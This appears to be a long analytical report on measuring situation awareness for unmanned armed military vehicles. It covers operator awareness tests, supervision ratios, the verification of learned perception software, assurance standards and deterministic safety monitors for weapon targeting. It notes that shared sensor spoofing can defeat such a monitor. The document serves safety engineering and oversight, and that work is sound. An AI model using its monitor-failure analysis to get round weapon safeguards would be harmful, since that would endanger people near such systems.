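With the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), testers avoid this problem by asking questions while the task continues and the screens stay on. They record whether the operator answers correctly and how long he takes. A quick answer suggests that he already knew the answer or knew where to find it. A slow one may only mean that he was busy, so testers can mistake a heavy workload for poor awareness. The questions are also an extra task, and asking about the gun may prompt the sergeant to check it. In this case he looks at the false display and quickly gives the wrong answer, which would count as good awareness if the testers scored only speed.

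In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, operators rate themselves. The short version asks how well they understood the situation (U), how much attention it demanded (D) and how much attention they had to give (S), each on a scale from 1 to 7. The score is

awareness = U − (D − S).

The mistaken sergeant feels that all is well. He might rate his understanding a 6, the demand a 3 and his supply of attention a 5, for a score of 8. A more alert colleague who notices that the status light disagrees with the position of the gun might answer 4, 6 and 5, for a lower score of 3 despite knowing more. Self-rating is easy to do and works after a live exercise, but it measures how confident and stretched people felt. Endsley, who defined the three levels of awareness, published a meta-analysis in 2020 on how objective and subjective awareness diverge, which is listed among the publications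 of her company, SA Technologies.

Testers can also measure whether the operator did the task properly, instead of measuring awareness. This is closest to what a safety engineer wants to know, but it can miss an error that happens to do no harm. If the sergeant would have failed to notice someone walking in front of the gun, he still passes as long as nobody does so during the test. Good equipment can also conceal poor awareness, but it doesn't always make up for it. The inquiry into the USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner in 1988, found that the crew had misread data that their equipment had recorded correctly.

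For a programme choosing among these measures, it is important that the scores change when the display or workload changes and that they predict performance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared SAGAT and SPAM on both properties and on the methodological objections to each. The broader *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) combined fourteen systematic reviews covering more than 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. It found limited evidence of validity and reliability for most of the tools. Probing techniques, especially SAGAT, had the most extensive evidence of validity. The review suggests SAGAT as current best practice but reports concerns about its usability.

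Salmon's earlier review, *Situation awareness measurement*, was less encouraging about military command and control, where it found no valid and reliable technique yet for measuring awareness. The relevant knowledge is spread across many people in many places, and it is hard to pause everyone's work at once to test what they know.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies and 265 effect sizes, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. An operator with a good awareness score is therefore more likely to perform well, but the score can't replace a test of the task itself. The sample requirement covers both what the sergeant reports before arming and whether he stops the sequence in time.

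Sensors on the operator's body could remove the need for questions. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, recorded brain activity while people worked on a complex task and monitored automation, partly because SAGAT's freezes limit its use in the real world. They recorded electrical signals from 29 participants and blood oxygen in the brain from 24. The approach is still some way from becoming a requirement. *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, a review by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, started from the problem that nobody knew which physiological signals best track awareness.

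### How many vehicles one person can supervise

A base with four patrol vehicles would rather employ one sergeant than four. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood gave that name to the number of robots one person can operate at once and related it to two times that engineers can measure. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. The formula that Cummings and Mitchell start from is

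fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

If a vehicle can run alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4. While the first vehicle runs alone, the sergeant can attend to three others for 20 seconds each before the first needs him again.

On this schedule, the sergeant is busy for all 80 seconds of every cycle, well over the 70 per cent level. Three vehicles would keep him busy for 75 per cent of the time and two for 50 per cent, so the limit under that criterion is two. The formula also assumes that the vehicles are identical and independent, and that the sergeant turns to each one as soon as it needs attention.

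Cummings and Mitchell relaxed the last assumption. A vehicle may have to wait because the operator is dealing with another one, or because he hasn't noticed that it needs help. They added the waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

With 20 seconds of waiting, the fan-out drops to 60 ÷ (20 + 20) + 1 = 2.5, or two whole vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell stress that even the corrected figure is an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles someone can control. A safety engineer would want to know the longest wait as well as the average, since one long wait is enough to cause a collision.

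To measure the waits, the researchers had twelve people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The participants were students, reserve officer trainees and serving military personnel. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones in service. A different group of three used each of the four versions of the software. The simplest version showed the schedule as a table, and the second drew it as a timeline. The third also warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes. The most automated version armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with thirteen.

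Waits were longest when the operator hadn't noticed the problem, averaging 263.7 seconds, compared with 81.5 seconds while the operator worked out and sent a solution and 35.0 seconds in a queue. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. In the harder session, including the waits cut the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software.

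The version with the veto had the smallest reduction, 36 per cent. The software handled arming and firing, but people in this simulation still failed to notice when a drone needed their attention, which can happen when people supervise automation. In the version that offered advice, a feature that the designers had added to spread the workload unexpectedly made awareness worse. Users became fixated on resolving the busy periods that the software predicted and neglected the drones.

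Three people per version is too few to support the exact percentages, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. The finding that unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting is more reliable, since it held in both sessions. Pace also mattered in another simulation study, *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, which tested three rates at which the software prompted operators to consider a new plan. Rapid replanning could overload operators and reduce the whole system's performance, partly because they didn't agree on when to accept the prompts.

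In 2007 the Department of Defense said that no quantifiable data existed, which was too strong if it covered simulations. Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which a single operator controlled one to twelve aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. But a range of one to twelve was too wide to have helped a programme manager much.

### What swarm experiments add

The number of vehicles that one operator is said to be able to handle has grown since then. OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, developed swarms of small air and ground vehicles for use in cities. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), one team designed its system so that a single operator could deploy and monitor up to 250 vehicles. A second team tested in a field exercise whether one operator could command more than 150 in tactical manoeuvres. *From Warfighting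 Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports that, by the later exercises, this second team could consistently field large swarms that worked from mission-level objectives.

These numbers measure how many vehicles an operator can command, but for an armed swarm, his awareness of what they are doing matters more. An operator could order 150 vehicles to surround a building with one instruction and still not notice that one of them had turned towards a crowd.

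Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested something closer to this. Their 34 participants, recruited online, watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished between two and four seconds into each clip, and at the end participants named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, 16 people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the swarm size changed by no more than two from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones, and the size changed by up to 16.

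Small changes in swarm size had little effect on accuracy, but they did affect how hard the task felt. A swarm of a given size tended to feel the same or easier if the previous one had been slightly smaller, and the same or harder if it had been slightly larger. When the size changed by eight, this difference disappeared, but accuracy fell after every increase and rose after every decrease.

The researchers interpret the large jumps as a shock that resets the operator. They may be right, but they had predicted that larger jumps would push workload further from its baseline, and it moved closer. They also based the pattern on averages and standard errors and reported no significance tests. The participants were members of the public who watched short clips. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most of this monitoring.

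Even so, the study shows a gap in the usual way of setting an operator-to-vehicle ratio. Testing operators with four vehicles throughout does not show how they perform in the minute after a colleague's console fails and four become eight. A requirement for one operator to control several vehicles should cover performance in that minute. It should also not rely on workload ratings alone, because in these studies the ratings and accuracy often did not change together.

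### Whether the concept explains anything

In the mid-1990s Charlie Billings, a veteran of aviation safety, asked a large audience of human-factors scientists whether they needed situation awareness at all to explain why people see, miss or remember something. "It's a construct!" he told them. In 1995 the psychologist John Flach warned that the concept could become circular. We would say that an operator responded wrongly because he had lost awareness, and that we know he had lost it because he responded wrongly. Because this explanation fits any accident, it can't be used to predict one.

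Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticised concepts of this kind more broadly. They argued that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into things researchers can measure, that nothing can prove them wrong, and that people soon apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. Their main example was complacency, the idea that people relax too much when automation works well, but the criticism applies equally to awareness. "The sergeant didn't look at the left-hand screen for forty seconds" is a finding, unlike "the sergeant lost situational awareness", and an engineer can use it to decide which screen to move. They wanted researchers to concentrate more on features of performance like this and less on uncertain states of mind.

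Cummings and Mitchell's experiment shows how easily this reasoning can become circular. They recorded a loss of awareness whenever a drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing, but some of those operators may have seen the problem and been thinking about it. The experiment therefore inferred lost awareness from the same delay that lost awareness was supposed to explain. The delay was real in either case, so the correction to the fan-out stands.

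Endsley replied to the critics in 2015 that the concept is scientifically grounded and that operators need it. She answered the charge of circularity by arguing that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance. In SAGAT, researchers ask the sergeant about the gun before anything has gone wrong, and he may know everything and still act badly, or know little and succeed by luck. The moderate association in the 2026 meta-analysis supports her, since awareness and performance would match almost perfectly if they were the same thing. Her argument works for direct questions with checkable answers. It is much weaker for self-ratings that operators give after they know the outcome, and it fails for accident reports that infer lost awareness from the accident.

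Other researchers keep the concept but dispute who has the awareness. In *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, Stanton, Salmon and Walker call it one of the most controversial topics in their field and compare three rival models. One is distributed situation awareness, which Stanton describes in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* as oriented to the system rather than the individual. On this view, the knowledge needed for a task is spread over people and equipment, and each part must reach whoever needs it. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a response to Dekker, goes further, arguing in its subtitle that "it is systems not people that lose situation awareness".

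In the case of the repair crew at the fence, the duty log shows that the crew is out and the camera shows a figure, but the sergeant sees only the camera. A test of the sergeant alone could miss this fault, because he might pass easily in a simulator where the testers brief him on everything in the log. The distributed view would also require log entries to appear on his screen within, say, ten seconds. This is a real improvement, but a criterion for the sergeant himself is still needed, because information elsewhere in the system doesn't help if he lacks it when he turns the key.

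The dispute over the concept of situational awareness matters less to someone writing requirements than its intensity suggests, because a requirement that specifies correct answers, times and actions would satisfy Endsley, and most of it would satisfy her critics. The dispute matters more after an accident. Critics of the concept have cited a man in jail on a charge that, they argue, would not have existed if the human-factors profession hadn't supplied the idea.

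### Who sets the thresholds

A programme can take its methods from published research, but it has to work out its own numbers. In its 2007 guide, the Department of Defense made each programme responsible for determining how many systems one operator can safely control, and wanted operators' awareness to be evaluated in realistic scenarios in the environment where the system would operate. Neither that guide nor the 2021 one gives a ratio of vehicles to operators. Under the 2021 guide, designers should prioritise and minimise the operator's actions as the number of vehicles grows.

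Hunt and colleagues note that the number of vehicles one operator can manage varies so widely with the task, the interface and the behaviour of the swarm that a universal figure is impractical. Supervising four slow vehicles on a perimeter road is very different from supervising four aircraft over a city. But without a common figure, the official who accepts the risk has nothing to compare a programme's threshold with, and a programme that is behind schedule can choose a limit its operators already meet. The official's best protection is to ask how the threshold was derived. If a five-second limit is calculated from a 15-metre strip, a walking speed and two measured delays, anyone can check it and see that it doesn't cover someone running.

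Thresholds for use during a mission are the least settled. In 2021 the Department wanted systems to detect deteriorating performance in whoever controls them and notify the operator or the commander. SAGAT can't be used on a real patrol because it requires pausing the task, and workload questionnaires come too late. For now a programme would have to rely on cruder signs, such as slow replies and missed alarms, and set its own limit on missed alarms.

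## What would have to be known about a machine's awareness

A tester can ask a sergeant whether a gun is armed and compare his answer with the facts. If software decides when a patrol vehicle brakes, or which figure by a fence to mark as hostile, testers need similar evidence about the software. Engineers can score many of its parts, but they have no agreed way to turn those scores into a characterisation, meaning a tested description of what a machine can perceive, infer and predict, under which conditions, and how it fails.

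### Awareness without consciousness

In this engineering sense, a machine is aware of a situation if it holds estimates of the relevant facts, the estimates track those facts closely enough for the task, and its actions depend on them. No safety requirement depends on whether the machine also experiences anything. *A Concept for Autonomous Problem-Solving in Intralogistics Scenarios* (2025), a paper on factory transport, cites a formal definition by Müller and colleagues, who treat situation awareness as a function that relates a set of measurements and the present situation to the context and the upcoming situation. Testers can probe such a function by changing one thing in the scene, such as putting a person where there was a shadow. If the vehicle's estimates stay the same, it isn't aware of the person, even if it has sharp cameras.

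Machines are easier to test than people in one respect, because software can log its estimates continuously and engineers can compare the log with a record of the real scene. Testers who use SAGAT have to freeze a simulation to find out what an operator believes. Critics have called the human concept circular, and *AI Awareness* (2025), which applies the three levels to AI, warns of the same problem in explaining changes in a machine's behaviour by its situational awareness. The log helps here too, because an estimate recorded before an accident is evidence that doesn't depend on the accident.

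*Humanoid Factors* (2026), a paper on the design of humanoid robots, presents the 2005 collision of NASA's DART spacecraft as a classic loss of awareness. The spacecraft hit another satellite after failing to maintain accurate navigation data during its approach. As with human operators, calling this a loss of awareness adds little to the finding that the spacecraft's navigation data were inaccurate.

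Researchers differ on how much situational awareness should include. *AI Awareness* separates it from metacognition (spotting one's own potential errors) and self-awareness (knowing one's own limits). It rates autonomous vehicles high on situational awareness but credits them with neither of the others. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) instead assumes an agent that is aware of its own capabilities as well as its surroundings. An armed vehicle needs this broader awareness because, if ice covers the camera and the software doesn't register the fault, it can mistake a blank image for an empty road. In 2021 the Department of Defense listed sensor failure and degradation under loss of "platform situational awareness", which suggests that its safety engineers also wanted a vehicle to monitor itself.

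### What testers can measure at each level

Perception software is measured by its detection rate, the share of people present that it detects, and its false-alarm rate, how often it reports someone who isn't there. A more sensitive setting usually raises both. Suppose the software detects 99 per cent of people and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks of an empty road, and one check in 1,000 has a person on the road. In 100,000 checks, it detects 99 of the 100 people and raises 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. A crew whose vehicle keeps braking for false alarms will be tempted to make the software less sensitive, which will cause it to miss more people.

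Whether a detection rate counts images or people matters as much as the percentage itself. Someone walking past the camera appears in dozens of images, but the vehicle only has to detect him once, while it can still stop. A detector with a modest score per image could do this reliably, while one with an excellent score could fail if its few misses all occur at long range, when there is still time to brake.

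For comprehension, testers usually measure how often the software assigns a figure to the right class and which classes it confuses. They need both measures because mistaking an intruder for a soldier has different consequences from the reverse. Testers can also measure calibration, the match between the software's stated confidence and its success. If it labels 1,000 figures "soldier" with 90 per cent confidence, about 900 should be soldiers. The Department of Defense noted in 2007 that an operator who relies on a system to separate hostile from friendly may need to know how reliable its answers are, to know when to use them.

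A classifier can be well calibrated and still be useless. If 95 per cent of the people who approach a fence are friendly, software that labels everyone "friendly, 95 per cent" is perfectly calibrated but never identifies an intruder. A classifier may also lack a suitable class for the person it detects. If engineers trained it to choose between "soldier" and "intruder", it will give a farmer one of those labels, perhaps with high confidence.

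Comprehension includes more than naming objects. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats understanding a scene's meaning and significance as a step beyond perception, even perception that takes the situation into account. *Situation Aware Locomotion for Dual Mobile Cobots in Shared Environments* (2026) gives the example of a mobile robot approaching an intersection, which may be safe alone but unsafe when another robot is approaching the same zone. Perfect data on one robot's position and speed wouldn't reveal the difference. The paper represents the situation through a short list that includes each robot's pose and load, who occupies the shared zone, and any predicted conflict. Engineers can draw up such a list for a warehouse, but for a perimeter road in wartime they may leave out the item that matters, such as the repair crew in the duty log.

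*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* argues that inference requires a formal representation of knowledge, which current AI based on machine learning doesn't support. The claim is about knowledge that engineers can inspect and manage. A large learned model may still often infer that a man with wire cutters and a new roll of fencing is repairing the fence, but a safety engineer would have trouble showing when it will do so.

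The most natural score for projection is the distance between where the software predicted a person would be and where the person went. Averaging that distance can be badly misleading. Suppose the software predicts positions two seconds ahead, and is wrong by 20 centimetres for 99 people who keep walking and by 3 metres for one who steps into the road. The average error is about 23 centimetres, which barely reflects the one error that could have killed someone. Testers should therefore score sudden moves separately.

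Prediction is also hard to test separately from the vehicle's own behaviour. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* describes projection as central to path planning, which requires estimates of where others will be and how likely a collision is. If the patrol vehicle slows down because it predicts that the soldier will step back, he may hear it and stay where he is, and nobody then learns whether the prediction was right. *A Concept for Autonomous Problem-Solving in Intralogistics Scenarios* names the prediction of future scenarios as a research gap even in industrial settings, where nobody is trying to deceive the machine.

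Errors accumulate from one level to the next, so the overall score can be lower than the score at any single level. Suppose the software detects 99 per cent of people, classifies 95 per cent of those correctly, and predicts the movement of 90 per cent of the correctly classified people well enough. It gets all three right for about 85 per cent of people (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90). This figure is too high if the engineers tested the classifier on clear, well-framed photographs, because on patrol the detector also passes it partial views, such as a torso half hidden behind a post.

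A judgement may not need every level of awareness to be equally good. The vehicle should brake for any person in the road, so its software doesn't need to tell a soldier from an intruder to make that judgement. A machine's awareness therefore has to be assessed separately for each judgement, and a single score for the whole vehicle would be of little use.

### What became of "information, intelligence and method of control"

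The 2007 guide ran into this problem when it replaced "adequate situational awareness" with information, intelligence and method of control. It covered method of control in detail. The Department of Defense defined five levels of authority, from receiving and passing on secondary images to full control that includes launch and recovery. It also distinguished the points at which a controller can act, from a single actuator to a group of vehicles. The guide gave intelligence only one sentence and no scale. A programme could therefore state exactly who may steer the patrol vehicle, but it had no terms from the guide for specifying how well the vehicle must understand what is in front of it.

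The precept's explanatory table has the same imbalance. It describes three accidents or near misses:

- A controller steered one ground vehicle while unknowingly watching video from another.
- A drone crashed into a pond because left and right on the hand controller were reversed when it flew towards its operator.
- A drone that had landed safely sped up towards a waypoint where its mission plan set a taxi speed of 130 knots, and ran off the runway. Automated planning had produced the error, and the operator couldn't interpret the plan because it was in hexadecimal code.

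All three cases are mainly about what a human could see or how they gave commands. The runway accident comes closest to a failure of machine comprehension, since a system that understood taxiing would have rejected a taxi speed of 130 knots, but so would a simple speed limit.

The closest thing to a requirement on the machine in the 2007 table is a statement that the information-processing capabilities of both human and system should suit the operation, and that the workload should not exceed either's capabilities. According to the table, this was the only precept that the policy study didn't map to existing policy, because the subject was unique to unmanned systems and earlier policy hadn't dealt with it. A programme that wanted a threshold for the machine's intelligence therefore couldn't find one in earlier policy either.

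The phrase was already in the draft precepts of October 2006. Kratovil's briefing that month recommended that programmes do a dedicated analysis of information, intelligence and control alongside their analysis of the human interface. The phrase had gone by 2018, when *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Demmick and Fornoff, 2018) listed a precept that called only for a means of command and control. In 2021 the Department of Defense recommended a "command and control analysis" in place of the one Kratovil had described.

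The renamed precept's stated scope is still operational situational awareness and feedback from the controls, but its purpose has changed. In 2007 the purpose was to keep the operation within safe limits, warn of anomalies and steer away from developing hazards. In 2021 it was to provide enough resources, in time, to process functions that matter for safety. An engineer could meet the 2021 aim with a fast computer and a reliable radio link, without showing that the software interprets a scene correctly.

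The 2021 table also includes a rule that AI will not affect the processing or display of safety information. The rule is sensible for the light that shows whether the gun is armed, but it can't apply to a vehicle that uses AI to detect people, because the AI produces the safety information.

### A chart that ends in "TBD"

Both the 2018 briefing and the 2021 guide contain a chart of how far engineers can verify different kinds of function.

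| Kind of function | Verification, 2018 draft | Verification, 2021 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic (simple data processing) | Verifiable | Verifiable |
| Automated (expert systems) | Technically verifiable | Formally verifiable |
| Behavioural autonomy (machine learning in the 2018 draft) | Non-verifiable | Partially verifiable |
| Cognitive autonomy | TBD | TBD |

The 2021 chart also lists the complexity and the outputs of cognitive autonomy as "TBD" (to be determined). The discussion around the chart doesn't explain why "non-verifiable" became "partially verifiable". Demmick and Fornoff had described methods for reducing the risks of AI as "at best immature", and the Department of Defense put an accepted verification process for AI outside the scope of its guide.

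*Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Alex, 2018), another version of the 2018 briefing, reports that the existing precepts assumed software that moves between states in a sequence its programmers had fixed. It also reports that there was no guidance on safety testing for autonomous functions or on analysing the safety of AI software.

Conventional verification compares software with a specification. The Department of Defense acknowledged in 2021 that a function learned from experience may not have one. Engineers can specify a result, such as "detect any person within 40 metres", but they use machine learning because they can't list every combination of clothing, posture, light and background in which a person might appear.

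The conditions of use may also differ from those in the training data. The guide recommends that programmes document the environments and scenarios for which they designed a system, and alert operators when they use it outside those conditions. This works for obvious changes, such as deep snow, but less well for subtle ones, such as a new type of streetlight or a unit with unfamiliar helmets. The guide also warns that a learned model may perform better by relying on biases in its data, then fail when the data shift. If most intruders in the training images appeared at night, the software may partly have learned to recognise darkness, and tests with the same bias would not reveal this.

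Errors in learned software also tend to occur together. Suppose a detector misses a person in 1 per cent of images. If the misses were independent, it would miss the same person in ten successive images about once in 10²⁰ attempts. But a man whose coat matches the hedge behind him is hard to detect in all ten images. Sending four vehicles with the same software wouldn't help much, since all four may miss him. Four human sentries would also make mistakes, but probably not all the same one.

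In war, an enemy may search for a situation that defeats the detector and then create it repeatedly, whereas accidents on civilian roads usually happen because an unusual situation arises by chance. A captured vehicle would let the enemy run this search in private.

### Three million trials

Suppose a programme wants evidence that the software misses a person in the vehicle's path no more than once in a million encounters. It stages *n* encounters, and the software detects the person every time. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

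(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 59 simulated watches in the sergeant's requirement come from the same equation. For a bound of one in a million, *n* is about three million.

At five minutes per encounter, one vehicle working day and night would need more than 28 years, and a hundred vehicles would need about three and a half months. If the software failed once, the programme would need about 4.7 million encounters to support the same bound on the failure rate. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, because a fleet of 100 vehicles that each meet 100 people a day has a million encounters every 100 days.

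The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent, that they have the same mix of conditions as real use, that the software stays the same, and that testers recognise every failure. Each assumption is difficult to meet on a test range and even more difficult to meet in war.

Independence is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the programme collects its three million encounters in 3,000 sessions of 1,000, each with one location, one group of people and one kind of weather. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials in a session and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If ρ is 0.1, the three million encounters are equivalent to only about 30,000 independent ones, and the bound weakens to about one in ten thousand. The programme can't estimate ρ from these results, because a test without failures doesn't show whether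 failures cluster.

A failure rate is an average over a set of situations, and the mix of situations changes whenever the enemy changes. An opponent who has found a camouflage pattern that works will keep using it, so the failure rate against him may be close to one. After each software update, engineers also have to argue that the old trials still apply or run them again.

Misidentifications are easier to detect on a test range, where someone knows where every person was standing, than on a battlefield. If the software marks a farmer as hostile and the gun fires, the report afterwards may record the farmer as a dead intruder. The error is then counted as a correct identification, which improves the software's recorded accuracy.

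Simulation makes it practical to run three million encounters, but the results then depend on how accurate the simulator is. If simulated fog affects a simulated camera less than real fog affects a real one, more runs only measure the wrong thing more precisely. US defence rules therefore require programmes to verify, validate and accredit the models and simulations that support their purchasing decisions, according to the Department of Defense's 2021 guide.

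A few thousand varied trials can still expose common failures and show which conditions cause them. But they can't establish that a failure is very rare, so a programme that claims such a low rate needs another argument for it.

### What current standards ask for

Several bodies have tried to set out what that argument should contain. In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. The British Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in 2024. Civil aviation has an established software standard, DO-178C, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning. For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera works as designed but can't detect a pedestrian against a low sun.

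| Approach | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | A safety case for each learned component, with requirements derived from the system's hazards, justified training data, and tests on data that the developers haven't used | The acceptable failure rate |
| JSP 936 | Governance, responsibility and assurance throughout an AI system's life | The tests and pass marks for a particular system |
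| US defence guidance | Measurable criteria, rigorous verification and realistic trials | An accepted way to verify AI |
| DO-178C | Code traceable to requirements, and tests that exercise the code | What such tests show when the behaviour depends on learned numbers |
| EASA guidance | A defined domain of operation and assurance of the learning process | Advanced automation with little human involvement, in the 2024 edition |
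| ISO 21448 | A search for scenarios in which a system without faults is still dangerous | How to show that few such scenarios remain undiscovered |

These approaches mostly examine how developers built and tested the software, because the finished product is hard to verify directly. This is reasonable, since poor training data are a good reason to distrust a detector, and a reviewer can find them without staging a million encounters. But careful development is only indirect evidence of good performance. Two teams could follow AMLAS equally well and produce detectors with very different failure rates.

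The civilian standards also fit war poorly. An airline or a carmaker can define where its product will operate and refuse to use it elsewhere, but a commander has less choice about where the enemy attacks. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for dangerous scenarios they haven't yet thought of. Armed vehicles need the same search, but the standard is normally applied to roads, where, unlike in war, few people want the camera to fail.

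Recent research on machine awareness hasn't provided the knowledge needed. *Humanoid Factors* emphasises the need for rigorous benchmarks to test awareness in AI models. A benchmark would at least let a buyer compare two detectors on the same scenes. It would not show how either performs on other scenes, and developers might tune their software to the published test.

### Behaviour learned after the test

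All of this evidence describes the software as it was when it was tested. In a 2021 guide, the Department of Defense recommended that newly learned behaviour not affect safety functions until someone has validated it. The vehicle may record what it has learned, and engineers can analyse the record after the mission. The guide also suggests collecting data without giving the software any control, for example by fitting a perception system to a crewed vehicle to gather data for a pedestrian detector that a later unmanned vehicle will use.

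To enforce the rule, a designer can isolate the learning function and provide a switch to turn it off, so that the vehicle keeps the decision logic it had when the mission began. If learning stays on, the vehicle can change that logic during the mission, and the earlier validation no longer holds. Learning can also make supposedly identical vehicles differ, so if one of the base's four vehicles continues to learn on patrol, tests of the other three no longer apply to it.

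The guide is inconsistent about when the switch may be on. It states that a system must not be able to act on new behaviour before validation, but a few paragraphs later it allows learning during a mission if the value of the changed behaviour justifies the risk of using unvalidated logic. For braking or target recognition, the stricter statement is safer to follow, and it agrees with the precept.

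The guide also raises the possibility of validating new behaviour during the mission. The vehicle would then have to carry a test more trustworthy than the behaviour being tested. It would also have little evidence, since even 300 flawless encounters in one night would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in 100.

### Bounding behaviour with a checkpoint

Engineers who can't fully characterise a function can still limit the harm it causes by putting a deterministic checkpoint between the function and its effects. The Department of Defense's main example is ASTM F3269-17, a standard practice for unmanned aircraft. It places a complex function that engineers can't fully verify inside a framework they can fully verify. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with fixed limits, and a simple recovery function takes over if the aircraft crosses one.

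On the patrol vehicle, a checkpoint for the gun could work in this order:

1. It gives the targeting software a task and the limits that apply.
2. The software returns a plan with a direction, a time and a length of burst.
3. The checkpoint compares each number with its limit.
4. If the plan is outside the limits, the checkpoint rejects it and keeps the gun safe.
5. If the plan is inside them, the checkpoint authorises it or sends it to the sergeant with the result of the check.

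The 2021 guide recommends limits on how long a function runs, where it may act, and how much it may influence the vehicle's movement. It also recommends separating safety-critical software from the rest, for example by running a vehicle's stability checks on a different processor from its navigation. Demmick and Fornoff thought separate bounding software was especially useful when an autonomous function produces an unexpected solution, because the bounding software can reject the solution without having to interpret it.

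A monitor can also reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the targeting software proposes a dangerous shot once in 1,000 attempts and the monitor lets through one dangerous proposal in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous shot gets through once in a million attempts. By the rule of three, about 3,000 trials of the software and 3,000 deliberately dangerous proposals to the monitor, all without a failure, would give at least 90 per cent confidence that neither rate is higher than one in 1,000. Testing the combined system directly would take about three million trials instead of 6,000.

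The saving depends on the targeting software and the monitor failing independently, which they may not do if they share sensors. Suppose both get the vehicle's position from one satellite receiver, and false signals mislead both once in 10,000 attempts. Dangerous shots would then get through about 100 times as often as calculated. Even with its code working correctly, the monitor would compare the gun's direction with a sector drawn from the wrong position, and could approve a shot towards the village.

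A checkpoint also needs a safe alternative to the action it prevents. Keeping a gun from firing is usually simple, but stopping a vehicle may leave it blocking a road that an ambulance needs. If the limits are too tight, the monitor will interrupt so often that crews want it switched off, while limits that are too loose will permit most of the behaviour it was meant to stop.

The Department of Defense allows a human operator to serve as the checkpoint, although people are not deterministic and may approve a plan one day and reject the same plan the next. An operator can notice things that the written limits do not cover, but only with the awareness, time and recent video needed for the judgement.

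The guide also suggests setting confidence boundaries for a learned model and rejecting any prediction outside them, so that the decision goes back to a person. This helps with errors made at low confidence. If the model labelled a farmer "intruder" with 98 per cent confidence, the prediction would pass the check, and such errors are likely when the scene differs from the training data.

A monitor can only check what it can sense. To enforce a rule against firing on someone who is surrendering, it would have to recognise surrender, and the programme would then need to characterise the monitor's awareness as well.

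## When awareness is shared or handed over

When a person has to check the software's decisions, as the sergeant would on the patrol vehicle, his usefulness depends on what he knows when the software goes wrong. By then he may have watched it work correctly for hours.

### The argument for a human supervisor

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argued on grounds of safety alone for keeping a person in the loop. If a weapon needs a person's authorisation for each engagement, that person can halt it before it does further damage. A weapon without this fail-safe could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and others of the same type might fail in the same way at the same time. Scharre calls the harm a system could do before anyone corrects it "damage potential", which depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the correction takes.

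The argument has four premises:

1. The machine will sometimes make a dangerous error.
2. The supervisor will notice the error.
3. He will understand it in time.
4. He will be able to act, and his action will take effect.

Few people would dispute that machines err. Scharre holds that better design and testing can make failures in complex systems rarer but can't eliminate them. The other premises are less secure, and their weaknesses compound. If the sergeant noticed 90 per cent of dangerous errors, understood 80 per cent of those in time, and acted effectively on 95 per cent of the ones he understood, he would stop about 68 per cent of all dangerous errors (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95).

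A supervisor is more useful when errors come in a series. If faulty software fires at a wrong target every five seconds and the supervisor takes 18 seconds to stop it, the software fires four times. If each shot needs the supervisor's approval, they may wrongly approve one and refuse the next. But a single air-defence missile can destroy an aircraft and kill its crew, so the supervisor has to catch the error before the launch.

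### How people lose track of a machine that works

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch for faults and take over when the automation fails. People are bad at watching for rare faults, and the cases the automation can't handle tend to be hard. The person who takes over is also out of practice, because the automation has been doing the routine work. More reliable automation can therefore make the supervisor's job harder.

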